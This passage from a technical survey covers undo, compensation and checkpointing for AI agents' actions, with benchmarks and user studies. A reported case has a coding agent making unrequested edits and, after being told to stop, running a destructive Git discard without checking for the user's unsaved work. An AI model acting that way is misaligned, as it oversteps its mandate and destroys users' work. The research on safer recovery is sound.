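| Someone edited another paragraph | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Later edit lost | No undo, later edit kept | No undo, later edit kept |

Restoring the saved file always reproduced the original exactly, even when this destroyed someone's work. The same problem appeared in a database test, where an agent created a table, somebody added a row, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state, so a test that checked only for a match would have reported success despite the lost row. A restoration therefore also needs a check that legitimate later work is still there.

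One database undo passed both checks. It preserved changes to other records, and it restored a record's old value only if the record still held the value the agent had written. In the revenue run, the equivalent is "set the price to 25 if it is still 20", which would leave a later correction to 22 in place.

The experiments also showed exceptions to a standard undo in Git. The registry lists a commit, which records a new version of a project, as restorable because the soft reset command can undo it. This worked for ordinary commits. But when the commit completed a merge of two branches, the reset restored the files and the branch position without the markers of a merge in progress, so a new commit would look like an ordinary edit. If a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

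Whether closing a browser tab can be fully reversed depends on the browser and the type of text field. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich-text editor. Each of these tests used only two or four small examples, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

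### Sagas and reverse-order compensation

Database researchers dealt with compensation before AI agents existed. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all, and one that lasts for hours can keep other users waiting for the data it needs. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$, which they called a saga. Each short transaction $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$.

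Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car as a saga:

1. The agent books the flight ($T_1$). The booking takes effect at once, and other people can see that the seat is gone.
2. It books the hotel ($T_2$), which also takes effect at once.
3. It tries to book the car ($T_3$). If this succeeds, the saga is complete.
4. If the car booking fails, it leaves nothing behind. The system cancels the hotel ($C_2$) and then the flight ($C_1$).

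In general, if transaction $T_j$ fails, the full sequence is

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1.$$

This is linear undo with compensations in place of inverses, and the reverse order has the same purpose. But the guarantee is weaker because other people can act on the intermediate results. For example, a traveller who found the hotel full may have booked elsewhere before the agent cancelled its booking.

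Compensating for one step alone is possible when its compensation can change places with every later step, as in Prakash and Knister's method for editors. With two steps, the condition is that these sequences have the same result:

$$T_1\,T_2\,C_1 \quad \text{and} \quad T_1\,C_1\,T_2$$

If they do, compensating for $T_1$ late is as good as compensating immediately, and $T_2$ can stay. For example, a traveller can usually cancel a hotel and keep a rental car. This fails if the car company will deliver the car to that hotel, or if a later step changed the hotel booking. It can also fail if a deadline has passed, such as the one for free cancellation.

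Some compensations should not run in reverse order. In the revenue run, a saga would compensate for the email first, then undo the report, then the price. But a useful correction has to contain the right figure, which doesn't exist until someone has restored the price and rewritten the report. A cancellation can still go first because it needs no new information.

### Compensation in agent frameworks

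SagaLLM, the system by Chang and Geng, brings sagas to agents and uses its dependency graph to choose which bookings to cancel. It relies on a language model to write the plan and match each action with its compensation. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, leave less of this to the model. Their software sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. When a call fails, it does the following:

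1. It tries the call again if the fault looks temporary.
2. It asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If neither works, it compensates for every completed call in reverse order. To cancel a flight, for example, it takes the booking reference from the response to the original call.
4. It adds a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

Developers can tell RAC which tool compensates for which, either in the agent's settings or in the tool's own description. If they don't, a language model has to infer the pairing. The Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for describing agent tools, has no field for this information, so Perera and colleagues add one.

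The tests of RAC used three tasks whose instructions didn't mention the failures that would occur. Each method had three attempts at each task with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs while machines fail temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop cleanly when machines fail permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Cancel two flights after the third booking fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

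The comparison is small, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it. Even with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method, including RAC, failed all three attempts at the flight task, which was built to require several compensations. When the researchers removed SagaLLM's limits for the permanent-failure task, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. In a simulation this wastes computing time, but real cancellations can cost money.

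RAC always rolls back everything, so it cannot compensate for one bad step and keep the rest. It also assumes that a tool without a compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this rule because printing cannot be undone, and raising an error after every print command would disrupt normal work. As a result, RAC would skip over a sent email just as it would a file that the agent had only read. *Can You Undo It?* instead treats unknown tools as irreversible. A sensible middle course for an undo tool would be to continue the rollback but list the effects that remain.

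### How well agents recover

*UndoBench* tests recovery from a common fault in online services, where a request succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. A payment might go through while the agent sees only a timeout. The benchmark runs each task twice under otherwise identical conditions, once normally and once with the fault. This separates agents that can't recover from the fault from those that can't do the task even without it.

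In the main study, two small Llama models attempted 12 workflows in 2,880 paired runs, with a fault in one run of each pair. They completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the normal run succeeded, the run with the fault also succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Simple retries produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3% of runs. The newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.2% of normal runs, but simple retries recovered only 21.5% of the runs they could otherwise complete.

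The time of the fault made a large difference. On four workflows where the researchers could interrupt a change partway through, the two newer models recovered at these rates:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change made, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

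An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. (Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" more narrowly, for actions that change nothing.) A key only works if the service checks it, and only three of the 12 workflows used services that did. When the researchers added this check to every service, recovery with the newer models rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates. In the simple-retry tests, the surrounding software resent requests automatically, so those failures are weak evidence about the models' judgment, but they do show that a capable model can't make up for a service that accepts the same payment twice.

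*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the models themselves. It tests whether agents that use a computer through mouse and keyboard can return to an earlier state without a saved copy. The researchers collected runs that succeeded on every replay. They stopped each run partway, took it off course, let the agent try to get back, and then replayed the rest of the original actions. A recovery counted only if the screen matched and the task still succeeded, because a hidden setting can be wrong even when the screen looks right.

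Agents that continued with the task rarely returned to an earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, the best open model at ordinary tasks, recovered in under 1% of cases on average. Telling an agent to return to a specific earlier state raised the success rate by an average margin of 17.86%, with the largest gains for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. So these models had some ability to recover that they didn't use on their own, but even the best often failed.

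Adding recovery had little effect on success in whole tasks. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and lowered EvoCUA-32B's from 54.9% to 51.6%, both within the variation between runs. Some agents behaved as if a faulty recovery had worked. One kept looking for a font in a menu that was no longer on the screen. An undo tool should therefore restore saved copies where it can, and check the result itself when it has to rely on an agent to return to an earlier state.

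### Duplicate effects after a restore

Restoring a checkpoint can also cause duplicate actions. An agent that has lost its record of sending an email or making a payment may do it again. According to the documentation for Golem, a platform for running agents and other long-lived programs, calls to outside services run again after a rewind and may return different results.

Idempotency keys help less after an agent is restored than after a lost confirmation. An automatic retry sends the same request, so its key matches, but a restored agent may word the request differently. UndoBench calculates its keys from the task, the tool and the arguments, so a reworded email would count as a new one. Conversely, two identical payments that the user wanted would share a key, and the service would ignore the second.

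The remedy is to record which effects the agent has released and keep that record where a restore cannot rewind it. In their study of failed agent runs, Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often lack such a record. For the revenue run, an entry could hold the recipient, the attached report, the time, the result and the step that produced the report. Each entry's key should identify the purpose, such as "this month's revenue report for this client", so that a reworded version still matches. After a restore, the software would check the record before sending anything and tell the agent if an earlier version had already gone out.

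*Always-On Agents* argues that outside commitments must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized them. If the entry records that link, a user who undoes the price can also find the email that needs correcting. Compensations need entries too, because a system that crashes halfway through a rollback may otherwise run some of them twice and send the client two corrections.

### Holding effects until a commit

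A system can avoid some compensations by waiting. Some email programs already do this briefly, holding a message for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel it. CoAgent delays calls that have no reverse script. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task:

1. *Prepare.* The agent's file changes go into a separate copy of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there, but nobody else sees them. Emails, messages and other outside effects go into an outbox.
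2. *Validate.* At the end, the system checks the changes and waiting effects together, using a record of which results led to which effects.
3. *Commit or abort.* If everything passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the effects. Otherwise, it discards both. It can also hold a single effect until a person approves it.

Each effect in the outbox has an idempotency key and a status. If the system crashes, Cordon doesn't send a released effect again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

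Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows designed to end in a harmful effect, such as leaking a password through a summary. An ordinary agent let all 45 effects through, stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built these tests around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would handle unexpected problems. In a separate test of failed file changes, Cordon rolled back in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. It could resume in 12 when the files were instead reset with Git and leftovers deleted.

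Cordon's automatic check probably wouldn't have caught the wrong price, because the agent had permission to email the client and nothing in the report was secret. But Cordon would have given a person time to notice the mistake. This works only for tools that go through Cordon, since a plugin that contacts a service directly bypasses the outbox.

### A correction email or a held email

Suppose the user reviews the revenue run after step 7. The table compares what happens if the agent sent the email at step 6 with what happens if the system held it.

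| | Sent at step 6, corrected later | Held until the review |
|---|---|---|
| If the user finds the wrong price | The client gets 20,000, then a correction to 25,000 | The client gets one report, with 25,000 |
| Work needed after restoring the price | Rewrite the report and send a correction | Rewrite the report and replace the held email |
| What may remain | Decisions the client made using 20,000 | Nothing outside the company |
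| If the user misses the error | The client has 20,000 | The client gets 20,000, only later |
| If the report was right all along | No delay | A delay and an extra approval |

While the system holds the email, step 6 is as easy to undo as a file change, and selective undo works on the whole run. The price, the report and the email can be corrected without touching the typo fix, the currency field or the test. Holding the email helps only if the review catches the error.

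A rough calculation shows when the wait is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that an effect is wrong, $r$ the chance that the review catches it, $L$ the loss from releasing a wrong effect, including the cost of compensating for it, and $D$ the cost of holding and reviewing one effect. Holding pays off when

$$q\,r\,L > D.$$

If one email in 50 is wrong, the review catches half of the errors, and each review costs $5 in time and delay, then holding emails for review is worthwhile when a wrong one would do more than $500 of damage. A mistake could easily do that much damage in a client report or a large payment, but not in a routine message to a colleague.

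Requiring approval for each action can interrupt users often. *Can You Undo It?* applied a policy of asking before every compensable, hard-to-recover or irreversible action to recorded runs from two benchmarks. In 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have stopped to ask 1,904 times. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without an interruption. Saving private files beforehand would have removed just one of the 1,904 questions, because a backup doesn't help with an order or a booking. With an outbox, a user can review several effects at once instead of answering a question for each. In Cordon's tests, the version that approved everything needed 45 approvals for 45 workflows and took about 31 seconds per task instead of 26. A person would need more than those five or so extra seconds to read a report, so real delays would be much longer.

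Some actions can't wait for the end of a run. An agent arranging an airport transfer may need the flight number from a confirmed booking, and one that asks a client a question needs the answer. The user has to approve such actions when they come up or accept the risk. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools so that more actions can be compensated, which for the trip could mean booking a refundable fare. The revenue email is much easier to handle because no later step needed a reply, so holding it until the review would have delayed only the client.

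## Whether people can predict and use selective undo

Holding an email for review helps only if the reviewer finds the mistake and can undo it without damaging something else. Even with a correct undo algorithm, the reviewer has to choose what to undo and predict roughly what will be left. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from programmers and artists undoing their own work. There is less evidence about people who supervise agents, and it is more recent.

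### How often programmers go back

Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, analysed 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people. Backtracking here means returning code to an earlier state, with or without the undo command. They traced the history of each element in the code's structure and looked for times when it returned to an earlier form.

The study found 15,095 instances, or 10.3 an hour, ranging from one character to thousands. Of these, 9.5% were selective, meaning the editor's ordinary undo command could not have produced them. That is about one an hour, so a programmer would encounter such a case several times in a day of editing.

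People deleted or retyped the code by hand in 34% of instances. Even if this included every selective case, people did at least 24.5% of all backtracking by hand when ordinary undo would have worked. Retyping a word is often quicker than stepping back through a history, so people will probably bypass selective undo too when the repair looks small. In the revenue run, someone who notices the wrong price may open the settings file and type 25, and would then get no warning about the report from an undo tool.

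The logs record what people did but not why. Some code may have returned to an earlier form by coincidence, and the count leaves out programmers who wanted old code back but gave up. Logs are still a better guide to need than asking people. *Programmers Are Users Too* (Myers, Ko and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which developers spent about a third of their time navigating through code, often by scrolling, yet none mentioned scrolling when asked about obstacles. Most of the painters whom Myers and colleagues interviewed for Aquamarine said they would use selective undo often, but those predictions may also be unreliable.

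### Selective undo in a code editor

Yoon and Myers built Azurite, an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment, and presented it in *Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor* (2015). Azurite follows the inverse model. In *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* (2013), Yoon, Myers and Koo describe two ways to find the edit to undo. One is a timeline of all edits, which the programmer can filter. The other is a history of a single piece of code, which shows how that piece looked at each moment as the programmer drags a marker along the timeline. Azurite also has a search command.

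A timeline suits someone who remembers roughly when they made a change. The history of a single piece of code is more useful when someone can see that the code is wrong but doesn't know when it went wrong. People reading an agent's log are usually in this situation because they didn't make the edits themselves.

In a controlled comparison, developers with Azurite were twice as fast as developers with ordinary Eclipse. In usage logs, people often undid the changes to a whole block of code, such as a method, and left the rest alone. They only had to choose the block and an earlier version of it, without understanding each edit in between. Undoing a whole method also avoids some conflicts, because overlapping edits inside it are undone together, but it can still break another method that relies on the newer version.

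People can use selective undo quickly without being able to predict what it will do. In a text editor, a programmer can undo something, look at the result, and reverse the undo if it was wrong. Trial and error takes much more time and compute when each attempt re-runs part of an agent's work, and it is impossible once a correction has gone to a client.

A tool can reduce guesswork by showing the old and new versions together. Henley and Fleming (2016) tested this with Yestercode, an add-on for LabVIEW, where people program by connecting elements in a diagram. Fourteen professional programmers introduced fewer bugs when they could see earlier versions of their code beside the current one. They took about the same time and found the tasks less mentally demanding. The tasks involved changing code rather than undoing changes, but choosing what to restore requires the same comparison.

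Cascading undo is harder to show this way because it can change things the user isn't looking at. The 2006 study by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore supports cascading as a default, since people who undid something by hand tended to undo the dependent steps too. But someone working by hand sees each removal and can stop, while a single command makes all the removals at once, so the user has to know in advance how far it will go. The Aquamarine interviews showed that people's expectations about this aren't consistent.

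### Saying what to undo and what to keep

Myers (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction Techniques (IIxT)*, suggests adding AI to basic interface components such as menus, scroll bars and copy-and-paste. Very few commercial systems have offered selective undo, and Myers writes that "clunky UIs" have always hampered it. Myers proposes letting people say which operations to undo and which to keep. For example, a writer could ask to undo the formatting changes but keep the text edits, or to undo the changes to one paragraph and keep later changes elsewhere.

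These requests describe a kind of change or a place, so the user doesn't have to find the steps in a list, which would help someone who has never read the agent's log. For the revenue run, that person could say "put the price back to 25, fix anything that used 20, and leave the rest alone" without knowing that the report came from step 3.

The drawback, as Myers points out, is that a component that used to be predictable becomes probabilistic and may make mistakes. This is a particular problem for undo because people use it when something has already gone wrong. ChronoMem, for example, usually failed to find the exact version of an agent's memory that a request described. A strong model reading the whole log might do much better, but a person still needs a way to catch a misunderstanding before the system acts on it.

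One approach is to use the language model only to select the steps to undo. The person checks the selection, and an ordinary program carries out the undo. *ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar arrangement for editing slides. It turns a request into a plan of specific operations and changes the presentation only after the user confirms the plan. It also saves a copy of the file before each change and, after an undo, compares digital fingerprints to check that the restored file is identical.

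Fu and colleagues first interviewed ten people who often make presentations. They held back from using AI on nearly finished slides, partly because they couldn't recover quickly when it changed something they wanted to keep. So poor undo can also reduce how much work people hand over. In a later study with 14 people, the average workload score fell from 82.6 to 65.4 with ECHO. ECHO combines the confirmed plan and the file-level undo with other features, such as clicking on the element to change, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from undo.

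Clunky interfaces are probably only part of the reason selective undo remains rare. Even if an interface interpreted every request correctly, it would still run into problems when a flood fill's target is gone or the log never saved the old value. Some requests are also unclear because the user hasn't decided what they want. If somebody asks to undo the price change and keep the report, the tool has to ask whether to keep the report's existing figure or update it.

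### How much one undo should remove

Selective undo also requires deciding what counts as one action. In the 1990s, Myers's group at Carnegie Mellon University built Amulet, a toolkit for making graphical interfaces, in which commands formed a hierarchy. A low-level command, such as dragging the mouse, could invoke the command of a scroll bar or other component, which could in turn invoke an application command. Undoing the application command also undid the lower-level ones, so the user dealt with one meaningful action instead of a series of mouse movements.

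An agent's work has similar levels. If the agent uses a keyboard on the settings page, it changes the price from 25 to 20 by deleting the 5 and typing a 0. Those keystrokes are part of one tool call, which is part of a subtask, which is part of a turn (everything the agent does in response to one prompt). The table shows what happens when someone undoes the unit containing the wrong price at each level, assuming the whole run came from one prompt.

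| Unit | Steps in the unit | Result of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke | Typing the 0 | The price is 2 |
| Tool call | 2 | The price is 25, but the report is still wrong |
| Subtask "update the settings" | 2 and 5 | The price is 25 and the currency field is gone, but the report is still wrong |
| Subtask "report revenue to the client" | 1, 2, 3 and 6 | The price is 25, the wrong report is gone, and the email needs a correction |
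| Turn | 1 to 7 | The price is 25, all the agent's file changes are gone, and the email needs a correction |

Undoing too small a unit can leave a state that nobody intended, such as a price of 2, while undoing too large a unit removes good work. The two subtasks are equally sensible ways to describe step 2, but undoing one deletes a good currency field and undoing the other removes the consequences of the mistake. The second works better because its steps happen to follow the dependencies. Grouping steps therefore means guessing which ones a user will want to remove together.

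In Amulet, programmers decided which command invoked which when they wrote the application. Nobody does this in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps, so the agent or another model would have to group and name them. A misleading name could do harm, because a user who undoes "fix the price" won't expect to lose a currency field that the model put in the same group.

Good grouping would reduce how much people have to read. If a turn contains 200 tool calls in ten subtasks of 20, someone who recognizes the right subtask from its name has to look at ten names and then 20 calls, or 30 items instead of 200. They could then undo the whole subtask or only some of its calls. The coding tools that save one checkpoint per prompt can only undo whole turns. Turns are the easiest unit to explain, but undoing them discards the most work that the user wanted to keep.

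### Feeling in control of an agent

In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested the interface of TaskVM, a system for supervising agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. The user sees a list of facts instead of a list of the agent's steps. Each fact has up to three entries: the value the user wants, whether the agent must leave the fact alone, and the value now on the screen. For the revenue run, the user could set the desired price to 25 and protect the currency field. If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM first shows which steps it can restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for.

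In the main study, 37 people supervised an agent with TaskVM and with a chat interface. Most had little experience with such agents. Both interfaces used the same recording of the agent's work, so a lucky run could not make one interface look better. The recording included scripted problems that required the user to step in.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 4.63 |
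| Trust in the agent (1 to 7) | 5.54 | 4.36 |
| Correct interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 |
| Median time to intervene | 85.3 seconds | 65.7 seconds |
| Questions about the current state answered correctly | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| People who used rollback | 11 of 37 | 2 of 37 |

The differences in perceived control and trust were statistically significant, but those in time and correct answers were not. Only eight people answered the questions about the current state with both interfaces, so the study was unlikely to confirm a difference even if one existed.

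People clearly felt more in control with TaskVM, but they were no more successful. Of the 37 participants, 18 succeeded only with TaskVM, 18 only with chat, one with neither, and none with both. If the successes with each interface had been distributed among participants at random, the chance of no overlap would be about one in a billion, and differences in skill should have made some overlap even more likely. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how individuals intervened. A more plausible explanation is that something in the study's design, such as which tasks each person received with which interface, largely determined who could succeed. If so, the equal success rates are poor evidence about whether TaskVM helps or hinders recovery.

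The rollback figures are more informative. People made 13 of the 17 rollbacks with TaskVM without being told to, in tasks whose script didn't call for an undo. This may be partly because TaskVM had a visible rollback control, while people using the chat interface had to think of asking. The agent's work was a recording, so no rollback had to repair a real application.

In a separate automated test with real execution on simulated applications, TaskVM restored the protected earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore command, failed in all eight of their trials. TaskVM's reliability in this test fell well short of the confidence people reported, although six trials are too few to estimate a failure rate. One of the harder rollback tests also failed because of an unfixed timing fault. An undo button could make matters worse if it raises trust more than reliability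 and people check less as a result.

Fourteen participants came back to use TaskVM on their own tasks with a live agent. Their average workload score was 15.5 out of 100, compared with 25.2 for the same people using TaskVM in the main study. But they had chosen the tasks and had more practice, and the follow-up had no second interface for comparison. They were also the people who had liked TaskVM best. In the main study, it had lowered their workload by 24.7 points relative to chat, while those who did not return had found no difference. The follow-up did not test whether people understood or correctly repaired the state of their applications, so it adds little evidence about recovery. Two participants asked for automatic checkpoints where the agent was likely to fail, which would spare users from anticipating mistakes.

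### What people did when agents went wrong

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 real-world episodes from problem reports that users of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI posted on GitHub. In each episode, the agent or its controls did something consequential that the user hadn't expected.

Nobody reported noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only once there was damage. The lack of reports from before the action is partly a selection effect, because a user who stops an agent in time usually has no incident to report. The 16 late discoveries are more relevant because, by the time many of these people wanted an undo, other work could already have depended on the mistake.

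Late discovery can also mean that the saved copies contain the mistake. In one episode, an agent's shell command put an invisible character into a text file. The user noticed days later, after the damaged file had been saved to version control and the backups, so restoring from backup brought the damage back. Having many restore points doesn't help unless the user can tell which ones came before the mistake.

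Users' attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in six episodes, partly contained it in eight, and failed in another eight. In the remaining episodes, the user made no attempt or the outcome was unknown. One user typed "STOP" while Gemini CLI was making unrequested edits. The agent stopped, then tried to undo its edits with a Git command that discards changes, without checking whether the user had unsaved work. An agent that tries to undo its own mistake can therefore make a second one, which is a reason to keep undo in a separate program that shows its plan first.

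Some users couldn't tell which version of their work was current. After two restarts, one Codex user found the recent conversation missing and an old checkpoint displayed with a "Continue" button. The user had already completed the later work and didn't press the button, because it might repeat steps that had real effects. Yan sums up the question such users face as "which version of the state is real?" They have to answer it before they can predict what an undo will do. In related reports, a fault in the software that read the record made the displayed history stop at an old turn, even though the complete record was still on disk.

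Yan recommends that a recovery screen show what it will replay before offering to continue, and that it treat restoring the conversation, the files and outside systems separately. Both would help with the revenue run, where a user might otherwise think "restored" includes the email. Yan chose 30 well-documented episodes and coded them alone, with suggestions from an AI assistant, so the counts can't show how common such failures are. Most of the users were experienced developers, and other people would probably find recovery harder.

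### What carries over to other people's steps

The evidence from editors only partly applies to an agent's user, who did not perform the steps. The rate of one selective backtrack an hour depends on how people type and change their minds, so it gives almost no indication of how often an agent's user will need one. The habit of undoing dependent steps by hand carries over only if the user knows what those steps are. An artist knows which copies came from the star they drew, but someone reading the client's report can't tell from it that the revenue figure came from a settings file.

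Choosing by place and comparing versions should carry over best. People can see that a method or a paragraph used to be better without having written either version. TaskVM's list of facts relies on the same ability, since a user can recognize 25 as the right price without reading the log. This works only for errors visible in the result.

These are inferences from studies of other tasks. A direct test would give people the same faulty log with different undo tools and measure how well they recovered. The tools could be a rewind, an inverse of one step, a cascade, and a replay of the affected steps. People could also ask the agent to fix the mistake, which matters because many would try that first.

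Each participant would use every tool once, on a different log, and the researchers would rotate the pairings so that no tool always came with the easiest log. To find out what difference authorship makes, half of the participants would first carry out the logged steps themselves by following instructions. The rest would receive the finished log from an agent. The experiment would measure three things:

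- *Prediction.* Before confirming an undo, participants would state what will happen to each item. In the revenue run, these are the price, the report, the typo fix, the currency field, the test and the email. With the inverse, for example, the right answer for the report is that it will still say 20,000. Participants would also rate their confidence, and everyone would answer in every trial, so that the comparison didn't come down to eight people.
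- *Time.* The clock would run from opening the log until the participant declared the work correct, including any time spent waiting for a replay and checking its result.
- *Good work kept.* A program would compare the final state with a known correct one and count the good steps that survived. It would count the remaining errors separately, because a participant who did nothing would keep all of the good work.

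Two variations would make the results more useful. In some trials, the dependency graph would lack the link between the price and the report. The cascade would look complete but leave the error in place, and the researchers could measure how many people noticed. In other trials, the same mistake would appear in a log of 70 steps instead of seven. A rewind should be the easiest tool to predict at either length, but it would discard far more work in the long log. Comparing the two lengths would give a first estimate of how long a run must be before selective undo saves enough work to justify the extra time people spend understanding it.
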